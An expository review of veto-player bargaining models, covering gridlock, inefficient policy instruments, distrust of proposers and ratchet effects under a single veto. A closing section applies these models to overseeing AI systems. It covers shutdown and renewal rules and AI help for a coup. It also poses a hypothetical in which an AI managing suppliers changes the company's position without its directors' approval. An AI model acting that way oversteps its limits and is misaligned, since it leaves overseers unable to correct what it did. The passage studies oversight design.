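Rearranging this gives θ > c, where c = (δ/2) × (V(L) − V(R)) is her voting cutoff. If she prefers L as the next default, c is positive, and she votes for R only when its present advantage is large enough to make up for the worse default.

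The default affects the next period only if the players disagree then, because if they agree, they will choose the policy they both want. A player's cutoff therefore depends on what she expects to want when they disagree, which may differ from what she wants on average.

In Dziuda and Loeper's numerical example, patience is 0.95 and the same random shock moves both players' preferences. The first player's preference averages 1 and the second's averages 0.01, so the first strongly favours R on average and the second slightly favours it. But whenever they disagree, the second player wants L. She therefore defends L, voting for R only when her preference is above about 0.8. The first player votes for R whenever his preference is above about −1.25, which includes many periods when L would suit him better.

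| Second player's average preference | Periods in which preferences conflict | Periods in which votes conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34% | 77% |
| −0.1 | 43% | 92% |

With the first pair of preferences, the players want the same policy but vote against each other in more than two fifths of all periods. When this happens, they keep the policy in force even if they both dislike it. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's stated assumptions imply 38 percent where it gives 43, and solving its equation produces more conflict in the votes than it reports. These errors don't make the effect look larger than it is.

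The feedback in the budget example explains why such small differences in preference lead to so much conflict. A player who expects more disagreement also expects the default to last longer, so she defends her preferred default more strongly. Her opponent then expects more disagreement and does the same. The same players can sometimes settle into either mild or severe conflict, depending on what they expect of each other. If one of them always leans further towards R than the other, both are better off when the conflict is mild.

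### Complete gridlock

In the 2011 paper, the players stop responding to events if their preferences are far enough apart and they are patient enough. As patience approaches 1, their cutoffs grow without limit, and each votes for her own side in almost every period. This happens in the example where the second player's average preference is −0.1, even though both players would often benefit from the same policy.

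The 2016 article extends this result to players with arbitrarily similar preferences, provided that they are patient enough and certain other conditions hold. One such condition may be uncertainty about which player will lean further towards R. In the working paper, if the same player always leans further towards R, the bias disappears as the two players' preferences converge. But if separate shocks affect the players, so that either may lean further towards R, even very similar players can behave like committed opponents.

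Gridlock requires players who are both patient and expect each other to keep refusing. Today's choice affects a distant period only if the players disagree in every period in between. If they voted on their current preferences, they would soon agree on something, and the earlier default would no longer matter.

### What more vetoes add

A player who could decide alone would have no reason to fear the next default, because she could always change it. The same is true of the median voter under simple majority rule, as long as the voters keep the same order from left to right. The bias appears when moving policy left requires one player's consent and moving it right requires another's.

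A larger required majority therefore widens Krehbiel's gridlock interval and also makes each decisive player less willing to vote for a policy she currently prefers. His model leaves out the second effect because his legislators vote on what they want now. Policies outside his interval may also survive if legislators worry about being able to reverse their decision later.

In *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), which extends this work, Dziuda and Loeper identify three things that strengthen this effect: a requirement for broader consensus, a more volatile policy environment, and the prospect of more polarized policymakers in future. They conclude that earlier research underestimated how much checks and balances slow change. Volatility, the least intuitive of the three, strengthens the effect because frequent shocks make a legislator more likely to regret a policy that she cannot repeal.

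Players can also undermine a rule that favors one policy over the other. The US Senate's Byrd Rule allows filibusters against provisions in a budget reconciliation bill that would increase deficits beyond the years the bill covers. Supporters hoped this would keep deficits low, but it gives a legislator who might want a larger deficit in the next recession a reason to refuse a reduction in good times, because the deficit would be hard to raise again.

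Dziuda and Loeper worked through an example with three legislators. Under simple majority rule, the high-deficit policy is in force 69 percent of the time. A second rule requires unanimity to raise the deficit but only a majority to lower it. Under that rule, if the legislators vote only on their current preferences, the high-deficit policy is in force 55 percent of the time. If they also consider that the policy they choose becomes the default for the next vote, the share rises to more than 99.9 percent. A rule meant to favor restraint can therefore have the opposite effect, though these numbers come from one set of assumptions and are not an estimate for Congress.

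### Agreeing on a worse policy because it is easier to repeal

Sometimes the players escape gridlock by adopting a policy they all consider inferior. In *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019), two veto players can respond to a problem with an efficient policy or an inefficient one. The efficient policy is always better for both, but they may still choose the inefficient one because even its supporters will be willing to abandon it when conditions change.

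Suppose a left-wing party and a right-wing party can limit pollution with a tax or with detailed regulation. Each number in the table is a party's gain in one year compared with having no policy.

| | Tax, good year | Tax, recession | Regulation, good year | Regulation, recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing party | 19 | 2 | 15 | −2 |
| Right-wing party | 5 | −12 | 4 | −13 |

The first of two years is good, and the second is equally likely to be good or to bring a recession. In the second year, a coin toss decides which party makes a single offer that the other can accept or reject. If the second year is good, both parties will want the tax whatever they did before, so their first-year decision matters only if there is a recession.

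If the left and right adopt the tax now, the left will refuse to repeal it in a recession. The right would gain 5 this year but face an even chance of losing 12 next year, an expected loss of 6, so it rejects the tax.

If they adopt regulation instead, both parties will want to replace it in a recession. The left would propose the tax, which the right would accept because it is slightly better for the right than regulation. The right would propose having no policy, which the left would also prefer to regulation. The right therefore has only a one-in-four chance of losing 12 next year, an expected loss of 3, and it gains 4 this year, so it accepts regulation, as does the left. Without that option, they would have done nothing in the first year, and both would have been worse off.

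This solution works only when the parties' differences are moderate. If they nearly agree, they can expect to repeal the efficient policy when they need to. If they are very far apart, they cannot repeal either policy, so the inefficient one has no advantage. A stable environment also makes the inefficient policy less attractive, since the parties would be stuck with it for longer.

Austen-Smith and colleagues suggest that this helps explain US climate policy. In a 2011 survey, 47 of 51 prominent economists agreed that a carbon tax would be the less expensive way to cut emissions. Republicans nevertheless opposed market-based measures. In 2015 the Obama administration issued detailed regulations for power plants, which the next administration set out to repeal. The conservative commentator Jim Manzi had warned that a carbon tax would probably be "a one-way door". The case fits the model loosely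 at best, because the Obama administration wrote the regulations itself instead of negotiating them with Republicans in Congress, and Republicans had other reasons to oppose a new tax.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, is closer to the model because it was legislation. Austen-Smith and colleagues suggest that members who disliked financial regulation could accept its complicated rules because they expected they could undo them later. In 2017, the House voted 233 to 186 to undo significant parts of the Act. That vote is consistent with their account, but it cannot show why legislators chose those rules.

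### Sunset clauses and fixed defaults

A more direct remedy is to keep today's policy from becoming the default in later negotiations. A sunset clause does this by making a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the budget example, with low spending as the default, the conservatives would gain 3 from a one-year increase during a recession without weakening their position the following year, and both parties would vote for it.

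A legislature can also fix the default permanently, so that policy returns to the same point whenever the parties fail to agree. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, players then vote according to their current preferences because no vote can change the default. Dziuda and Loeper proved that some choice of fixed defaults, which may vary with economic conditions, gives the two players at least as much total benefit as an endogenous status quo does.

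Such arrangements already exist. The UK income tax lapses unless Parliament renews it each year. About a third of the US federal budget is discretionary spending, which falls to zero unless Congress approves it. According to the 2011 paper, 24 US states have laws that automatically close certain agencies, boards or commissions. Governments usually defend these laws as a way to check whether an agency is still useful, but Dziuda and Loeper's argument would apply even if nobody learned anything from the reviews.

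The choice of default is harder to settle, because a fixed default can increase the total benefit while making one player worse off. Suppose that spending in the budget example is permanently high, and a reformer proposes a fixed default of low spending. The conservatives would welcome this, but the progressives would refuse, because they would gain 6 in booms but lose 4 in normal years, which are twice as common. Both would accept a fixed default of high spending with temporary cuts in booms. Dziuda and Loeper suspect that negotiations over which default to fix could suffer from the same bias as negotiations over policy.

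The reform both parties would accept therefore makes policy more responsive but keeps the original default for normal years. If that default is extreme, policy returns to it whenever the parties disagree.

A single fixed default can also do worse than an endogenous one if conditions change rarely and different conditions call for different defaults. The players may then need to tie the default to something they can measure, as many countries do by linking pensions to inflation. But this is difficult when they disagree about what counts as a recession or how much damage pollution does. Austen-Smith and colleagues note that often no neutral body can judge whether the agreed conditions hold.

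They also observe that legislatures often extend laws beyond their expiry dates, sometimes under pressure from people who benefit from them. A veto player who opposes an extension can still block it, but may find this harder once an industry or a large group of voters depends on the law. An earlier version of their article gives an example in which players choose the inefficient policy even though they could add a sunset clause at no cost.

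A default of zero can also let whoever writes the renewal bill demand more, as Romer and Rosenthal warned about the plan to review federal programmes from a base of zero. Dziuda and Loeper's model leaves out this disadvantage because it has only two policies.

The players could instead give one of them the power to decide alone. If spending in the budget example is permanently high, both parties gain by letting the progressives decide, because the progressives would cut spending in booms and leave it high otherwise. Dziuda and Loeper's 2010 draft identifies cases in which each player would be willing to give up her veto and let the other decide. Players would be willing to do this only if their preferences often coincide. A player who expects her opponent to do something extreme would be unwise to give up her veto, however harmful the gridlock is.

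### Distrust of the proposer

Veto players can also reject a beneficial change when the proposer knows more than they do, even if the decision sets no default for future ones. A veto player who cannot judge a proposal on its merits has to ask why the proposer chose it over the alternatives.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) cites the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. President Woodrow Wilson had negotiated the treaty without consulting the Senate. Article X committed member countries to defend one another, and critics suspected that its real purpose was to shift power from Congress to the president. Wilson's refusal to rewrite the treaty made them more suspicious. The paper also cites the UK Parliament's three rejections of Theresa May's Brexit deal, in which some members suspected that the European Union had designed the terms to keep its leverage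 in later talks. These cases illustrate the idea but don't test it, because many legislators also objected to the agreements' stated terms.

In their model, a proposer privately sees a set of feasible policies and offers one to a responder, who can accept it or keep the status quo. With some probability, the responder can see exactly what each side would get from the offer. Otherwise she knows only that the proposer has made one. The proposer does not know whether she can see what each side would get.

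In the main example, each policy has a random value x, which averages 1. The proposer gets x and the responder gets 2 − x, while the status quo gives both of them zero. A policy benefits both sides if x is below 2, which is true of about 86 percent of possible policies. A random policy gives each side 1 on average, so their interests are broadly compatible.

The proposer, however, does not pick at random. Suppose he has eight feasible policies and always offers his favorite, the one with the highest x. That highest x averages about 2.7, so the responder would lose about 0.7 on average.

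Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the responder can evaluate the proposal, in which case she accepts it only when x is below 2. The risk of rejection gives the proposer a reason to moderate. In one set of eight policies, his favorite has an x of 4 and would leave the responder 2 worse off. The best policy for him that also benefits her has an x of 1.8. If she accepted every proposal she could not evaluate, the harmful policy would pass three quarters of the time and give him an average of 3. The moderate one would always pass but give him only 1.8, so he would still offer the harmful one.

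The responder therefore should neither accept every proposal nor reject all those she cannot evaluate. If she rejected them all, harmful policies would have no chance of passing, so the proposer would offer a mutually beneficial policy whenever he had one, and she would do better to accept.

In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy, she accepts about 17 percent of the proposals she cannot evaluate. With the eight policies above, the harmful one now passes about 13 percent of the time and the moderate one about 38 percent. The harmful policy gives the proposer an average payoff of about 0.5 and the moderate one nearly 0.7, so he offers the moderate one. He offers a harmful policy only when it is worth at least about three times as much to him as the best policy that would benefit both sides.

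As a result, 84 percent of proposals would benefit both sides, but the responder accepts only 34 percent of all proposals. Her caution is rational because a harmful proposal hurts her about five times as much, on average, as a beneficial one helps her, so she gains nothing on average by accepting a proposal she cannot evaluate. If she trusted the proposer more, he would offer harmful policies more often.

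More options make the problem worse. With three feasible policies, the responder accepts even if she can never evaluate a proposal, because the proposer's favorite is usually not too bad for her, but with four she no longer would. If she has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the offer, then as the number of options grows very large, almost every proposal benefits both sides, but her acceptance rate falls towards 25 percent because she rejects almost everything she cannot evaluate.

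### A more capable proposer

In the basic model, the proposer starts with a set of feasible policies. Ali and colleagues also consider a proposer who has to search for them. Policies turn up at random times, and at each moment he can offer one he has found or keep looking. Both sides prefer an early agreement to a late one. A more capable proposer finds policies faster.

If the proposer finds policies slowly, he loses by waiting, so he offers almost any policy that is reasonably good for him. The responder can then trust him even when she cannot evaluate the offer. If he finds policies quickly, he can pass over modest ones and wait for one that is better for him, which is usually worse for her.

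In the example, the responder breaks even on average when the proposer offers the first policy he finds with an x of at least 1, because such policies have an average x of 2. If he sets his minimum x below 1, she gains on average and can accept every proposal. If he sets it above 1, she has to reject some proposals, which makes waiting less attractive to him.

Suppose again that she has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the offer. Ali and colleagues compared a proposer who finds three policies per unit of time with one who finds six. They assumed that delaying a benefit by one unit of time reduces its value to roughly a third.

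| Policies found per unit of time | Proposer's benefit | Responder's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.097 |
| 6 | 0.504 | 0.063 |

The responder accepts all the offers she cannot evaluate if they come from the slower proposer, but rejects about two thirds of them if they come from the faster one. The loss from these rejections outweighs the benefit of a faster search, so both sides are worse off with the faster proposer.

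Greater ability does not always have this effect. A very slow proposer can become somewhat faster without losing the responder's trust. Once the responder has started rejecting some offers, she may also gain if he speeds up further, because offers of the same average quality reach her sooner. Greater ability does harm when it lets the proposer be more selective in his own favor and the responder has not become any better at checking the result.

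### Making proposals easier to trust

The proposer in the eight-policy example would benefit from limiting his own choices. Ali and colleagues compared the equilibrium with two ways of doing this.

| | Proposer's benefit | Responder's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Chance selects one of the eight policies | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Proposer must offer a mutually beneficial policy if he has one | 1.47 | 0.53 |

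Both limits help because they let the responder accept offers that she cannot evaluate. But she has to be able to believe that the proposer will keep to them. A proposer who promises to offer only policies that benefit both sides still has a reason to break that promise. Random selection avoids this problem only if she can verify that it was random, and it makes no use of the proposer's knowledge of which policies are best. The proposer prefers random selection only when the responder is unlikely to be able to evaluate his offers.

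The responder could also benefit from committing in advance to reject more of the proposals she cannot evaluate. If this commitment were credible, the proposer would offer fewer harmful proposals. But she would have to keep rejecting proposals even after they had become good enough to accept.

Making the responder better informed helps both sides up to a point, which in the example is when she can evaluate about two thirds of proposals. Until then, the proposer continues to offer harmful policies in 16 percent of cases. He gains because she becomes more willing to accept offers she cannot evaluate. Beyond that point, she already accepts all such offers, so more scrutiny only makes it harder for him to get harmful policies through. She continues to gain, but he starts to lose and may resist further oversight.

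Ali and colleagues suggest that bipartisan committees and greater transparency could help for this reason. They think the same reason may also explain why lobbyists spend so much effort educating regulators, even though a better-informed regulator is harder to fool. In an extension of the model, better scrutiny, up to the same point, also encourages the proposer to search harder for policies because he expects more of them to pass.

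Finally, the responder could require the proposer to offer a menu of several policies and let her choose one. If she can never evaluate them, she must pick at random, so a two-policy menu gives her an even chance of getting the proposer's second choice instead of his favorite. She is then willing to accept when he has up to six feasible policies, compared with three for a single offer.

A short menu can make agreement less likely when the proposer has many options. With a single offer, he must choose between a policy that an informed responder would accept and one that would exploit an uninformed responder. With two, he can offer both. In the example with eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can evaluate them, a two-policy menu reduces the acceptance rate from about a third to a quarter. The responder is still better off than with a single offer, because she can choose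 the beneficial policy when she is informed, but the proposer is worse off.

A responder who cannot evaluate the options will trust a menu only if it includes a large share of what is feasible. In this example, the required share approaches 37 percent as the number of options grows. A responder who cannot see the full set may struggle to enforce that share because she cannot tell how many options the proposer left out.

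## How a single veto player can move policy to an extreme

When today's policy becomes tomorrow's default, policy can move step by step towards the ideal point of a single veto player. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, showed how this can happen and tested it in a laboratory. Under the same rule, two veto players may refuse to change anything because they fear the default that a change would create.

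When the founders of the United Nations met in San Francisco in June 1945, delegates from smaller countries worried that the members with vetoes could impose decisions as well as block them. Nunnari's model supports that worry for committees that meet repeatedly and keep each decision in force until they agree on a new one.

### Dividing the same sum again and again

Three players divide a fixed sum of money in every round, and there is no last round. One player has a veto, and the other two, A and B, do not. In each round, a randomly chosen player proposes a division, which passes if the veto player and at least one other player vote for it. If it fails, the players use the default, which is the previous round's division.

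Each player wants as much money as he can get. As before, δ stands for patience. The veto player's ideal point is the division that gives him everything, which is the worst outcome for A and B.

If the players considered only the current round, the core would contain only the division that gives the veto player all the money. In any other division, A or B has some money. The veto player can propose to take one player's money and split it with the other, and the two who gain have enough votes to pass the proposal. Two veto players on a line can have a wide range of policies in their core, but here a single veto combined with majority voting leaves only one extreme policy.

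### Buying the cheaper vote

Suppose the veto player has 0.40 of the money, A has 0.60 and B has nothing. To pass his own proposal, the veto player needs the vote of either A or B. B's vote is cheaper because B has no money to lose.

B still won't give up his vote for nothing if he cares about the future. If he refuses the veto player's offer, he may be the next proposer and could then take A's 0.60. The veto player would agree because his own share would stay the same. If B accepts the offer, he will have less to take later. Nunnari calculates that the veto player must give B δ/(3 − 2δ) times A's share to get his vote.

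With a patience of 0.5, the least B will accept for his vote is a quarter of 0.60, or 0.15. If he refuses, he gets nothing in this round and future prospects worth 0.384, which he discounts by half to 0.192. If he accepts, he gets 0.15 now and future prospects worth 0.084, which he discounts to 0.042, for the same total of 0.192.

The veto player now has 0.85, B has 0.15 and A has nothing. At the next proposal the veto player makes, A will accept a smaller share than B in return for a vote, only a quarter of B's 0.15. The table includes only the veto player's own proposals.

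| Proposals by the veto player | His share if δ = 0.5 | His share if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

A and B also make proposals, but neither can reduce the veto player's share, because he rejects any cut once one of them has nothing. At most, either can take the other's money. Nunnari calls this a ratchet effect because the veto player's share can rise but not fall.

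Patience slows the veto player's gains because a patient player demands more in return for his vote. The veto player needs three proposals to reach 0.99 if δ is 0.5, but fifteen if δ is 0.9. He proposes in one round out of three on average, so that takes about nine rounds in the first case and 45 in the second. If the players care only about the present, he can win the vote he needs without offering anything in return, and take everything with a single proposal. If they have any patience, he can get as close as he likes to taking everything, but he never reaches it.

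All three players foresee this. A and B would do better together if both always refused to sell their votes, because they would keep 0.60 between them. But whichever of them has nothing can gain at the other's expense by selling his vote.

A bad default helps the proposer, as in Romer and Rosenthal's work on school budgets. Here the veto player helps create that default, because every proposal he passes leaves someone with nothing.

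### Accepting less in order to get more

The ratchet starts once A or B has nothing, and the veto player may accept a smaller share to bring that about. Suppose the veto player has 0.40, A has 0.40, B has 0.20 and δ is 0.5. If A proposes 0.35 for the veto player, 0.65 for himself and nothing for B, the veto player is willing to accept.

Under the old division, he would have had to give B 0.35 at his next proposal to win B's vote, keeping 0.65 for himself. Under the new one, he has to give B only about 0.16 and keeps about 0.84. The prospect of keeping more later makes up for the 0.05 that he gives up now. In Nunnari's equilibrium, whoever makes the first proposal leaves A or B with nothing, so this stage lasts only one round.

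In *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, a working-paper version of the study, Nunnari (2018) compared this with a committee that makes one permanent decision. In that committee, the veto player never supports a cut to his own share, and the outcome depends heavily on patience and the initial division. When the committee keeps meeting, the initial division affects how long policy takes to reach its final position but not what that position is.

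### The right to propose

A veto player who can never make a proposal gains nothing. Whenever A or B proposes, the proposer offers him his existing share and takes the rest. If he starts with 0.40, he stays at 0.40, and the latest proposer has the other 0.60. If A and B are equally likely to propose, each averages 0.30 over time, but the division in any one round is very unequal.

In Nunnari's equilibrium, the veto player again ends up with nearly everything if he has even a small chance of proposing. The next table uses starting shares of 0.40, 0.60 and 0 and δ = 0.9, with A and B equally likely to propose when the veto player does not.

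| Veto player's chance of proposing | Average wait for his proposal | His share after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | He never proposes | 0.40 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 rounds | 0.52 |
| 1 in 3 | 3 rounds | 0.55 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 rounds | 0.58 |
| Certain | 1 round | 1.00 |

A veto player who is more likely to propose raises his own share more often and gives up less for each vote. He gives up less because the player with nothing is less likely to get a turn to propose, and so loses less by supporting the veto player's proposal. If the veto player makes every proposal, the player with nothing will never get a turn and will vote yes without getting anything in return.

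Limiting a veto player's right to propose can therefore delay an extreme outcome for a long time, but in this equilibrium only removing that right prevents the outcome. Nunnari compares the US president, who has limited power over the congressional agenda, with the chairs of congressional committees, who have much more.

### The laboratory test

Nunnari tested the model at the University of California, San Diego, between November 2012 and February 2013, with 96 undergraduates in eight sessions of twelve. Each session had four groups of three, and each group had one veto player. The veto players were chosen at random and kept the role throughout the session, while the groups changed from game to game.

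In every round, a group of three students divided 60 tokens, worth $2. The computer drew the first default at random. Each student proposed a division, the computer picked one, and the group voted between it and the default.

To vary patience, the experimenter rolled a die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. The chance of another round was one half in four sessions and three quarters in the other four, which gave students the same incentives as a discount factor (δ) of 0.5 or 0.75. The less patient treatment had 320 group games and the more patient one had 160.

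The veto player's share rose over time in both treatments. In Nunnari's regressions, it started at about 23 tokens in the less patient games and rose by 3.2 a round, compared with about 21 tokens and 2.5 a round in the more patient games. These estimates imply shares of roughly 39 and 33 tokens after five rounds. Veto players in the less patient groups had significantly more tokens than those in the more patient groups in each of the first six rounds.

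Once a veto player had at least 40 of the 60 tokens, the chance that his share would fall below 40 in the next round was about 2 percent in the more patient groups and 3 percent in the less patient ones. No other type of division was nearly as durable.

The students also bought votes much as the model predicts. Veto players usually took tokens from the richer of the other two players and shared them with the poorer. When their proposals passed in the less patient groups, veto players gained about 13 tokens and their partners about 6. In the more patient groups, veto players gained about 8 and their partners about 9, which fits the theory that patient partners must be given more. Students voted mainly for their own gain, and each extra token raised the chance of a yes vote by 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points.

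The clearest departure from the theory was that fairly equal divisions often survived, although the model predicts that groups will abandon them immediately. When every member had at least 15 tokens, the next round's division also gave everyone at least 15 tokens 80 percent of the time in the more patient groups and 55 percent in the less patient ones. Divisions that mostly benefited the two players without a veto also survived more often than predicted, 67 and 29 percent of the time, respectively.

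The veto player also accumulated tokens more slowly than predicted. When he and one other student had most of the tokens, the chance that he would have at least 40 after the next round was 14 percent in the more patient groups and 24 percent in the less patient ones. The theory implies about 33 percent if the third player has nothing, since the veto player proposes a third of the time. Students without a veto sometimes gave him more than the model predicts. The model predicts no increase over the default, but their successful proposals gave him about 4 tokens more in the more patient groups and 7 more in the less patient ones.

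These results are good evidence that a veto holder can raise his share repeatedly, but weaker evidence that he will end up with everything. The games lasted only two or four rounds on average, and the longest lasted thirteen. Veto players held at least three quarters of the tokens in 24 percent of rounds in each treatment.

### When the others hold out

A and B could stop the ratchet if each expected the other to refuse to sell. Nunnari proved that when all three players are equally likely to propose and δ is below 0.6, such expectations cannot permanently protect any division that leaves A or B a share. When δ is above about 0.68, he found other equilibria in which all three players keep a share.

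Suppose each player has a third of the money, δ is 0.95, and everyone expects the ratchet to start if they abandon this division. A would have to receive about 1.16 times the entire sum to make up for what he would lose later. Nobody can offer him that much, so the equal division lasts. As δ approaches 1, any division that gives A and B equal shares above a quarter can last in this way.

Nunnari excludes these equilibria by requiring that a small change in the default change players' expectations only slightly. The equal-division example fails this requirement because moving a single cent would start the ratchet. Among equilibria that meet this requirement and a second one, which keeps a player's proposals consistent, the only outcome that can last is the veto player taking everything. The requirements make the theory more precise, but people may treat an equal division as special even when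 a nearly equal one is available.

The equilibria that Nunnari constructed do not explain why fairly equal divisions survived in the laboratory. When δ is 0.75, they protect equal shares for A and B only if each share is above 0.44, which leaves the veto player less than the 15 tokens he had in those divisions. When δ is 0.5, these equilibria don't exist. The students may have cared about fairness or been reluctant to start a fight, but the experiment did not test either explanation.

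*Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) reaches a more optimistic result about mutual protection. In one example, five players divide ten indivisible units. Player 5 has the only veto and makes every proposal, and a change needs three votes. Players 1 to 4 start with 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, and player 5 starts with none.

If there were only one round, player 5, who holds the veto, could take everything from players 3 and 4 with the votes of players 1 and 2. But if more rounds follow, players 1 and 2 know that he could then take their units with the votes of players 3 and 4, who would have nothing left to lose. Players 1 and 2 therefore vote against the first proposal to protect their own units. In general, bargaining stops only when three of the players without a veto have equal amounts and the fourth has nothing, such as 3, 3, 3 and 0, with 1 for the veto player.

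Applied to Nunnari's three players, Diermeier and colleagues' theory predicts that every division giving A and B equal amounts is stable. The disagreement with Nunnari comes partly from how finely the players can divide the money. Diermeier and colleagues assume that players are patient enough to prefer one extra unit in the next round to keeping their present amount now. With ten units, that requires a δ above about 0.92. Smaller units require more patience, and Diermeier and colleagues acknowledge that if players lack it, the veto player could eventually take everything.

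They also consider only equilibria in which the result does not depend on the order of proposals. Nunnari showed how much this matters with an example of two indivisible coins, one held by A and one by B. The veto player starts with nothing and makes every proposal. He first offers both coins to A, who accepts because two coins now are worth at least as much to A as what A could get by refusing. B then has nothing to lose, so he helps the veto player take both coins in the next round.

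Past decisions can also support moderation when neither side has a veto. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) models two players who divide a sum of money in every round. Each can pay a small cost to commit to a demand, and if their demands are incompatible, they lose that round's money. When the players are patient and the cost of committing is low, there are equilibria in which both demand half in almost every round. If their agreements had no effect on the default, neither would ever commit to demanding less than everything. A default set by past agreements can therefore help two equally powerful players share, even though it helps a lone veto player take from the others.

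### More vetoes, and a veto for everyone

Giving another player a veto can end the mutual protection among players without one. Suppose that in Diermeier and colleagues' five-player example, players 1, 2 and 3 get 3 each, player 4 gets 0, and player 5, who has a veto, gets 1. If player 1 then receives a veto, he can protect himself and no longer needs players 2 and 3. The two veto players need one more vote, and player 4 will provide it because he has nothing to lose. Requiring four votes instead of three also upsets the division, because two players without a veto can then block a change without a third. The table shows one possible result of each reform.

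| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes, player 5 has a veto | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 also gets a veto | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Four votes, player 5 has a veto | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

After player 1 receives a veto, the two veto players might instead divide all ten units between themselves. Diermeier and colleagues proved that if a stable division can be changed without unanimous agreement, giving a veto to anyone who has a share of it makes it unstable.

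They present this as a challenge to Tsebelis's prediction that more veto players make policy more stable. His prediction still holds if adding a veto player doesn't change anyone's preferences between the default and a proposal, but in the example, the new veto does change them. Player 1 now supports taking from players 2 and 3 because he no longer fears that he will be next.

Nunnari also studied committees with several veto players. Suppose four players each start with a quarter of the money, and two of them have vetoes and can pass a proposal without the others. Only the veto players make proposals, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The first proposal gives the proposer 0.525, the other veto player 0.475, and the remaining two nothing. Neither veto player will accept less afterwards, so the outcome is both extreme and permanent. If a change also needs some votes from the players without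 vetoes, Nunnari finds that those players can keep something for a few rounds but may still lose everything within three.

A veto player cannot keep taking more from the others if they all have vetoes too. Anesi and Seidmann (2015), in *Bargaining in standing committees with an endogenous default*, found that if every decision must be unanimous, players' equilibrium payoffs are the same as when they bargain only once. Once they have divided the whole sum, any later change would take money from someone who can veto it.

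If all four players in Nunnari's example had vetoes, instead of just two, each would keep a quarter. But if one had started with 0.85 and the others with 0.05 each, the four vetoes would have preserved that division. Predicting where policy will end up therefore requires knowing who has the vetoes, who can make proposals and what the default is, as well as how many vetoes there are.

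## Whether many decision-makers tame an optimizer's goals

Companies and governments can do far more than any one person, yet they rarely pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences. One explanation is that many people inside them have to agree before they act. If so, the same people could restrain a powerful AI system that works inside such an institution, and many AI systems with different aims could restrain one another.

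The Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, a book by Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine L. Peterson, discusses how humans and AI systems can cooperate voluntarily. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that summarizes the book's proposal, people have spent centuries developing institutions, norms and rights that discourage interference and reward cooperation. The book proposes adapting these checks and balances to AI systems and supporting them with strong computer security. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests more specific measures, such as buying military AI from several providers and having several branches of government oversee it.

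Katja Grace, who studies arguments about AI risk, compares AI systems with corporations in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She examines the argument that superhuman AI systems will have goals, that most of those goals would be terrible for people, and that the systems will be capable enough to take control. She finds that most of the argument still seems to apply when she replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, and they can do things that no individual can. Few people expect corporations to destroy humanity, so Grace thinks the argument's proponents have to explain what makes AI different.

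Grace mentions three possible differences between corporations and AI. Corporations consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent, and corporations may also not be smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers her points or that a slightly different version of the original argument avoids them. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

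Only the first of her differences involves the number of decision-makers, and even that one may have little to do with vetoes. Employees might stop a harmful plan because it needs their approval, but they might also stop it because they share ordinary human values, fear prison or could tell a journalist. If they stop such plans mainly for those other reasons, a company that replaced them with AI systems could lose the restraint even if it kept every approval step.

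### When one willing helper is enough

Many decision-makers restrain an optimizer only if it needs all of them. Suppose a general plotting a coup asks three AI systems from different companies for help, and each has a one-in-ten chance of agreeing, independently of the others. If the general needs help from all three, the chance of getting it is one in a thousand. If help from any one is enough, the chance is 27 percent, compared with 10 percent if there were only one system to ask.

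Buying military AI from several providers therefore makes a coup harder if each provider controls something the plotters can't do without, but easier if the systems are interchangeable. The same distinction applies to an AI system that needs suppliers, customers or staff. A supplier who refuses its order has no veto if another supplier will accept it.

Even where the optimizer does need everyone's agreement, the effect depends on what happens without it.

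### What happens if nobody agrees

Suppose a company tests a new AI model before release and finds that it sometimes acts without permission. The model stays unreleased by default, so anyone with a veto over the release can keep it from the public.

This is a favourable case for vetoes because the default is caution, but a decision not to release a model doesn't settle whether the developer will keep using it internally.

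A system that is already running usually keeps running by default. Suppose three officers of a company share responsibility for an AI system, and one thinks it has become dangerous. The table shows what happens under different rules if the other two disagree.

| What all three officers must agree to | Result |
|---|---|
| Releasing the system | It stays unreleased |
| Shutting the system down | It keeps running |
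| Renewing its permission to run | It stops when the permission expires |

The officers' opinions and number of vetoes are the same in every row. A company that wants caution can require regular renewal, which works like a sunset clause, or let any one officer shut the system down.

Either rule will sometimes stop a safe system. If each officer has a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly objecting, and they judge independently, three officers will stop a safe system about 14 percent of the time. That error rate may be acceptable for a chatbot, but it could be terrible for a system that runs a power grid, where a sudden shutdown is dangerous too. The officers also need to be able to carry out their decision, which they can't do if the system is running on computers they don't control.

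### Acting before anyone votes

A president who acts first can leave Congress to undo the result, and an AI system that can act without permission could leave its overseers in the same position. Suppose a company lets an AI system manage its suppliers, but all three directors must approve any change of strategy. The system never proposes one. To get lower prices, it signs long contracts with one supplier and stops ordering from the rest, some of which go out of business.

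When the directors notice, returning to the old arrangement would be expensive, and one of them prefers the new prices. Her veto now protects a dependence on a single supplier that the directors never approved. The system could cause this just by pursuing low prices with enough freedom to change the company's position, without deceiving anyone or seeking more power.

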